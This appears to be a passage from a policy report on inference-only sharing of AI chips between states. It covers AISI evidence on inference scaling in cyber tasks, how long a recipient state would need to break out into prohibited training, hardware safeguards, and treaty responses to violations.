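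Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on advanced mathematics, expert-knowledge questions, and computer terminal tasks. Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most on the expert questions and software repairs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the number of tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance by about 25 percent on two software tests. On a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, which fits the calculation above.

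Cybersecurity tasks have such a check, because an attack either works or fails. AISI's tests of them produced some of the clearest gains:

| What AISI measured | Token budgets compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short cyber tasks | 10 million and 50 million | About 8% of tasks were solved only with the larger budget |
| Length of cyber task that frontier models complete 80% of the time | 2.5 million and 50 million | About 2 hours of skilled human work, rising to 14 hours |
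| Progress in multi-step attacks on simulated networks | 10 million and 100 million | Gains of up to 59% |

The first result comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study, and the last from AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. In the March study, an attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. Performance on the network attacks did not plateau, and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still improving at 100 million tokens. But AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones, and that such gains may not extend to all software work.

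Older models improved with a larger token budget but still trailed newer ones. AISI estimates that one recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks that take humans 40 minutes when given 2.5 million tokens, and four-hour tasks when given 50 million. With 50 million tokens, it outperformed frontier models given 2.5 million, which reached about two hours, but frontier models given 50 million reached 14 hours. The gap at equal budgets, measured in hours of human work, grew from about one hour and 20 minutes to ten hours.

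### A recipient with a tenth of the training compute

Suppose the supplier and the recipient each have a 70-billion-parameter model, but the recipient trained its model on a tenth as much text and so used a tenth of the compute. Each side has 32,000 H100s, which generate a trillion tokens a day, as in the earlier example. The supplier's model needs 100,000 tokens for a certain kind of task. The table shows what happens if the recipient's model needs 10, 25 or 100 times as many, a range that roughly covers the published rates for ordinary tasks.

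| Tokens the recipient needs, compared with the supplier | Tasks the recipient can do per day | Chips it needs to match the supplier's output | Share of a day's tokens it needs for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 million | 320,000 | 0.1% |
| 25 times | 400,000 | 800,000 | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 3.2 million | 1% |

The supplier can do 10 million tasks a day, so it keeps a large lead in how much work it can do. That lead hardly matters to someone who needs to do only a thousand tasks. An intelligence agency searching important programs for flaws could use less than 1 percent of the national service and, at the middle rate, get the results the supplier normally gets.

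The recipient might have to wait longer than the supplier. At 50 tokens per second, a single chain of 2.5 million tokens takes 14 hours, while the supplier's 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes. The recipient could avoid much of the delay by running separate attempts in parallel or by using fast fixed-model chips.

The supplier can also spend 2.5 million tokens on a task. If its model keeps improving with more tokens, it will solve problems the recipient still can't. The recipient therefore matches the supplier's routine performance but not its best. How much this protects the supplier depends on the task. Solving harder problems helps the supplier keep a lead in research, but it doesn't prevent harm if the recipient's model is already good enough to attack a power grid.

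### Ord's warning and the replies

Ord argues that test-time scaling weakens rules based on training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. He accepts that performance often plateaus even with more compute, but he expects companies to find ways to raise the plateau. He also thinks chip export controls and monitoring of large data centers will become less effective, because operators can spread inference over many sites.

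Some of Ord's other conclusions are more reassuring for a supplier. If each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Stolen or public weights also become less useful, because whoever obtains them still has to pay for the inference. The original essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), said that large-scale inference after release would lower the importance of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), but the later report says only "somewhat lower".

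This reasoning is a problem for inference-only sharing, because if a shortage of inference compute keeps a recipient from making full use of public weights, sharing removes that shortage. Ord also notes an exception for people who need only a few dangerous tasks done, such as finding information about biological weapons. The cost of inference would hardly stop them, and a wider range of models could become good enough for those tasks.

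Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote on a fellowship at the institute that drafted the treaty, replies that training compute still limits what a model can do. In the data, models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and scores leveled off in every period studied. The findings make the jump from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ look unlikely on these tests. But the analysis left out making repeated attempts and checking the results, the method with the largest savings in the 2023 estimates. Performance on AISI's network attacks also did not level off. The reply is therefore more convincing for exam questions than for hacking. Ruiloba Portilla is also less reassuring about Ord's other concern, that developers will use inference to produce training data for better models.

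Both sides would keep training thresholds. Ord suggests testing models with large inference budgets and perhaps setting a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Erben and colleagues would use thresholds to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, rather than tie a FLOP count to a fixed level of capability. This approach could work for a regulator that can examine each model, but an inference-only agreement often relies on the training limit itself to keep the recipient behind.

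### Will the supplier stay ahead?

The case for inference-only sharing as a way to preserve a lead depends on four premises.

A recipient that is barred from training a better model may still be able to download one. Rhodium Group notes that DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which was comparable to OpenAI's o1, appeared four months after it. One pair of models can't establish a typical delay, and developers could stop publishing their best weights. But as long as they publish them, the model gap can't be much larger than the delay between the best closed model and the best open one, and a training ban doesn't lengthen that delay. For a country that couldn't have trained a competitive model anyway, the ban may not affect the model gap at all.

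**The evidence suggests that extra inference only partly makes up for weaker training.** It closes part of the task gap where answers are easy to check. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a simplified mathematical model, in which more training leaves fewer very hard cases and makes each extra attempt more productive. Repeated attempts also help less when the answer comes too late or can't be checked, such as when predicting how a new tax will affect employment in ten years.

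**Whether the supplier can do more work than the recipient** depends on how many chips it shares and how well each side uses them. Somala argues that inference capacity is itself a source of power, because more automated researchers can explore more ideas at once and their discoveries may speed up later work. In his example, a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware but 30 times the efficiency can do twice as much inference. He based the example on the low cost of DeepSeek's R1 compared with o1 in early 2025. The advantage is unlikely to last if the efficient methods are public, since competitors can adopt them. Even without that advantage, a recipient could become much more powerful by running many copies of a model that is merely good enough.

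The capability gap may shrink while the agreement lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a recipient that now pays 25 times as much as the supplier for the same result could match the supplier's present cost in about 17 months to two years. To get the full reduction, it would need newer models, software and chips, and the supplier would also be advancing in the meantime. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts diminishing returns to both training and inference as compute grows. If so, the supplier's lead may shrink even if it keeps spending much more than the recipient.

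Inference-only sharing is therefore better at slowing a recipient's progress toward a new frontier model than at keeping the recipient from catching up with today's capabilities. It may be worthwhile for a supplier that mainly fears the next generation of models, but it offers much less protection against what a recipient could do with current ones.

### Which limits protect which gap

| Limit | Model gap | Task gap | Work gap |
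|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training with the shared chips | Prevents new models, but not the use of public ones | Little protection | None |
| Small pods with slow links | Hinders large training runs and may exclude very large models | Little protection | None |
| Approved or fixed models only | Strong on the shared chips | Partial, since users can still spend more on each task | None |
| Token limit for each task | None | Weak if users can divide the task | Little protection |
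| Hosted model service | The supplier chooses the model | The supplier can refuse some tasks | The supplier can ration use |
| Cap on total inference | None | Little protection | Strong if it covers all of the recipient's chips |

A supplier that wants to preserve the work gap needs a cap on total inference, because limits on training don't restrict how many copies of a model the recipient runs. AISI estimates that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week of work. At a billion tokens each, the national service could attempt 1,000 week-long tasks a day. If every attempt succeeded, that would equal the work of about 5,000 people. The estimate is based on software and cyber tasks and varies widely, but it suggests that an allotment meant for chatbots could also support a large automated research institute.

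The same cap would do little to preserve the task gap. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Thirty million tokens is 0.003 percent of the national service's daily output. If the supplier cut the allotment by 99 percent, most citizens would lose the service, but the government could still make more than 300 attempts of that size a day.

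Users could get around a token limit for each task by asking the model to summarize its progress and continuing in a new conversation. McFadyen and colleagues' software already does something similar to keep long attempts going. To enforce the limit, the supplier would have to link conversations across accounts, which would be easier with a hosted service than with chips in the recipient's buildings.

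A cap on inference, whether it limits chips or tokens, becomes looser as software improves, just as a training threshold does. If the supplier lowered the cap to compensate, a recipient might reasonably object that it was losing chips because its engineers had learned to use them more efficiently.

For a country with few chips of its own, an allotment sized to its population already works as a cap, so a separate cap would add little. But a rival with a large domestic supply could use the shared chips to free its own for research agents, just as it could for training, so the cap would have to cover every chip it owned. Few rivals would accept such a general limit on their computing power in return for a shipment of inference chips.

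## What happens if a recipient breaks the arrangement?

Breakout means using shared inference compute for prohibited training. A recipient may do this even after years of compliance, either openly or secretly. In an open withdrawal, it expels the inspectors and trains on every chip it has. In a hidden violation, it stays in the arrangement, keeps receiving chips, and trains only on the compute it can conceal.

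Better monitoring helps only against hidden violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty discussed earlier, acknowledges that its methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. It relies on export controls and enforcement to address those.

### How long a breakout would take

A recipient with 100,000 H100s, each doing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in training, would need about 29 days to do 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The same number of H20s, each doing an effective rate of roughly 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, would need about 193 days. If slow links between pods made training a hundred times slower, the H100s would need almost eight years.

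| Chips | H100s at full speed | H20s at full speed | H100s slowed a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 5.3 years | 79 years |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 1.7 years | 25 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 193 days | 7.9 years |
| 320,000 | 9 days | 60 days | 2.5 years |
| 1 million | 3 days | 19 days | 289 days |

The supplier should count the recipient's own chips too. With 100,000 shared H100s and 100,000 of its own, a recipient would need about two weeks. These times apply only if the recipient's data and software are ready and the run works the first time, but the recipient could do much of the preparation while still complying.

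A hidden run is slower because it uses fewer chips. On 5 percent of the 100,000 H100s, it would take about 19 months. The recipient could also do 80 percent of the run in secret over 15 months, then withdraw openly and finish in six days.

### Which limits would remain

A limit on training speed that the recipient can remove adds a fixed delay instead of lengthening every run. If the recipient needed 90 days to remove equipment that slows training a hundredfold, its 100,000 H100s would do less than one day's worth of normal training in that time. They would then finish the run in about four weeks, so the whole breakout would take four months instead of the eight years needed with the equipment in place.

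The times in the next table are rough judgments for a technically capable state, and nobody has tested them. "Never" means not with the hardware the state already holds.

| Safeguard | What the recipient would have to replace | Time needed | How visible this would be | What would still limit training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of ordinary chips | Nothing | Days | Obvious when inspectors lose access | Nothing |
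| Slow links enforced by network equipment | The equipment between pods | Weeks with spares in stock, months without | High while inspectors or cameras remain | Nothing |
| Fixed sets built into chips | The chips' security features | Months or never | Low inside a closed site | The size of each pod, if the security holds |
| Weak arithmetic, as in the H20 | The chips | Never | Large purchases of new chips might show | The chips' low speed |
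| Licences and approved programs | The chips' security features | Months or never, but weeks if all the chips share a flaw | Low, unless licence requests stop | The rules on any chip it can't unlock |
| One model fixed in silicon | The chips | Never | Large purchases of new chips might show | The chips' inability to run new models |
| Supplier-run machines on the recipient's soil | The supplier's staff and software | Weeks | Immediate | Any limits built into the chips |
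| Model hosted in the supplier's territory | All the hardware | Never | Large purchases of new chips might show | The lack of any chips to seize |

Slow links depend more than the other safeguards on who controls the building. Self-disabling enclosures would be harder to get around. Harack and colleagues suggest a rule that sealed equipment is automatically sent back for inspection if it loses contact with the verifier for more than a set time. That would help expose a hidden violation, but a recipient that had left the agreement would ignore the rule.

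### How quickly the supplier must act

The supplier can stop a run only if it can notice, decide and act before the recipient removes the safeguards and finishes training. Gan applies a similar test to a pause between rivals. In an illustrative scenario, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins. If it starts a year later, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because its computing power has kept growing. Inspectors who take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Because the scenario is illustrative, the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

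Monitoring can deter cheating without catching most of it. In Gan's model, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, because a country that gets caught loses the gains from cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A supplier worried about a dangerous model therefore needs a much higher chance of detection than one that only wants to make cheating unprofitable.

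Under the draft treaty, a government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A million H100s could finish the run before that explanation was due. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must agree to an inspection by consensus, so a recipient with a seat on it could block one. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would let the supplier act without first proving that training had taken place.

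Even a long notice period protects the supplier only if the limits stay in force and the chips leave before it ends. The recipient could instead keep the chips, since they are on its territory. The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to build a frontier data center. The shorter period would let members leave quickly if an outsider began to catch up, but 100,000 unrestricted H100s could complete four training runs in that time.

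Petrie and colleagues suggest a stronger form of notice, in which chips enforce a commitment for a fixed time that even their owner can't revoke. The parties would renew each commitment well before it expired. If a one-year commitment came up for renewal after six months, a recipient that refused to renew would give six months' warning while its chips still blocked training.

Gan compares the problem to nuclear arms control, citing an American assessment of START, a treaty limiting strategic weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI supplier faces the same tasks, but its situation differs in other ways. Growing computing power shortens the time available even if everyone complies. An inference deal also leaves usable chips in place. If governments had instead dismantled the chips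 and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to break out, according to the draft treaty. Once training is finished, the recipient can copy the weights to ordinary disks, so taking away the chips no longer removes the model.

### Responses and why they weaken

Ending a hosted or rented service is the quickest response. Cloud companies already cut off customers, but Ansari points out that this doesn't stop a customer from using machines on its own premises. Losing the service also matters less as the recipient's own stock of chips grows. A recipient with 100,000 H100s could use 32,000 to replace the national AI service in the earlier example and still finish the training run on the other 68,000 in about six weeks.

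Letting licences lapse affects even chips in the recipient's buildings, though O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip might only slow down rather than stop. Petrie adds that a regulator could stop licensing chips that an inspector found missing, or delay licences more widely if a model showed very dangerous capabilities. But licences have to get shorter as the recipient's stock of chips grows. During a one-week licence, 100,000 H100s could do about a quarter of the training run, and a million could complete it twice.

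Cutting off spare parts works only against a slow breakout. At the failure rate Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, 100,000 chips would have about 48 failures a day. Even if each failure permanently disabled a chip, the recipient would lose only 1.4 percent of its chips during a 29-day run. Over the 193 days that H20s would need, it would lose about 9 percent.

Suppliers could also halt production of new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that this would be feasible as a last resort, because only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. This would limit the recipient's future growth but leave its existing chips running. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms weaken chip controls. If the compute needed for a given capability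 kept falling threefold each year, as in the estimate cited earlier, then in three years 100,000 H100s could reach in about one day a capability that takes them 29 days now.

Sanctions usually take months or years to hurt, so threatening them matters more before a breakout than during one. The draft treaty lists trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, with sabotage and military strikes as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence. It notes that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke expects reputation to be the main restraint on great powers that can't shut down each other's AI projects, but is unsure how much they will still gain from trade once some of them have advanced AI. A recipient with enough chips to build its own advanced AI may have less to lose from sanctions.

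Physical shutdown has a similar limit. *How to Catch a GPU* describes it as reliable because all the power to a monitored facility can be cut from a single point. After an open withdrawal, the recipient's guards would control that point. Harack and colleagues describe an arrangement where states keep AI development in large, known data centers and run some inference in movable containers. A state that left the agreement would then expose its development sites to attack, but not all of its inference. The arrangement would give little protection if the chips in the containers could also train models.

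### When the supplier breaks the deal

A supplier that cuts off a compliant recipient also breaks the arrangement, and many of the strongest safeguards against breakout make such a cutoff easier. The supplier can stop a hosted service in minutes and a chip with weekly licences in days, but it can't switch off an ordinary H20 it has already delivered. A fixed-model chip without licences protects both sides better, since the recipient can't use it to train a new model and the supplier can't disable it remotely.

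For other chips, the parties could set different rules for starting training and for stopping inference. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes chips that begin a frontier training run only after every party has approved it. If shutdowns also required shared approval, any one government could block training, but none could end inference alone.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that chips could keep enforcing agreed rules until the parties approved new ones. This could give weaker states a lasting say in how others use AI. It could also reassure a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI, which might otherwise use force while it still had the advantage.

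Each side could also put something valuable at risk. The draft treaty mentions switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, but a poor recipient would have no comparable power over its supplier. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes a different guarantee, in which the United States would keep chips in a jurisdiction it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke a promise to restrain its AI development. A supplier could guarantee service in the same way, but a country with powerful AI might consider the chips a trivial loss or be able to steal them back. The parties would also need someone to decide who had broken the deal.

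### Staged deliveries and mutual inspection

Delivering chips in stages lets both sides test the arrangement before they depend on it. The supplier can withhold the next shipment after a violation, and the recipient can keep its older systems running until the supplier has proved reliable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that access to chips gives Washington leverage in the Middle East, but warns that rushed deals could hand control of a strategic technology to countries whose interests only partly match those of the United States.

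The supplier can base the total number of chips it provides on how quickly it can respond to a breakout. If it needs 90 days to notice and stop one, it could supply about 32,000 H100s or 214,000 H20s before the recipient could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less time than that. To supply more, it would need limits that the recipient couldn't quickly remove.

The abandoned American Diffusion Framework also staged its allocations, but this was meant to keep other countries' data centers at least a year behind the most advanced ones. According to Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, authorized companies from most countries could have bought up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with limits of 270,000 for 2026 and 320,000 for 2027. Since 320,000 H100s could finish the example run in nine days, this schedule would have left little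 time to respond to a breakout.

Staged deliveries lose their effect after the last shipment. The supplier can avoid this by continuing to replace old chips. If it replaced a fifth of a 100,000-chip stock each year, the recipient would always stand to lose 20,000 new chips by cheating. The recipient would have to return or destroy the old chips, or its stock would keep growing.

Mutual inspection would address both sides' fears. The supplier's inspectors would count the chips and watch repairs, because Harack and colleagues warn that unsupervised hardware changes could undermine verification. A site of 100,000 chips with 48 failures a day might need permanent inspectors. The recipient's inspectors could check that promised replacement chips exist and examine the supplier's reasons for refusing a licence.

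The draft treaty's complaints procedure covers the misuse of enforcement powers as well as violations. An inference agreement could give a recipient that lost service the same right to an explanation within five days, but the recipient's licences would have to continue in the meantime. A recipient with 32,000 H100s could complete only about 6 percent of the training run in five days, so the supplier could safely wait that long, but waiting would be too risky if the recipient had a million.
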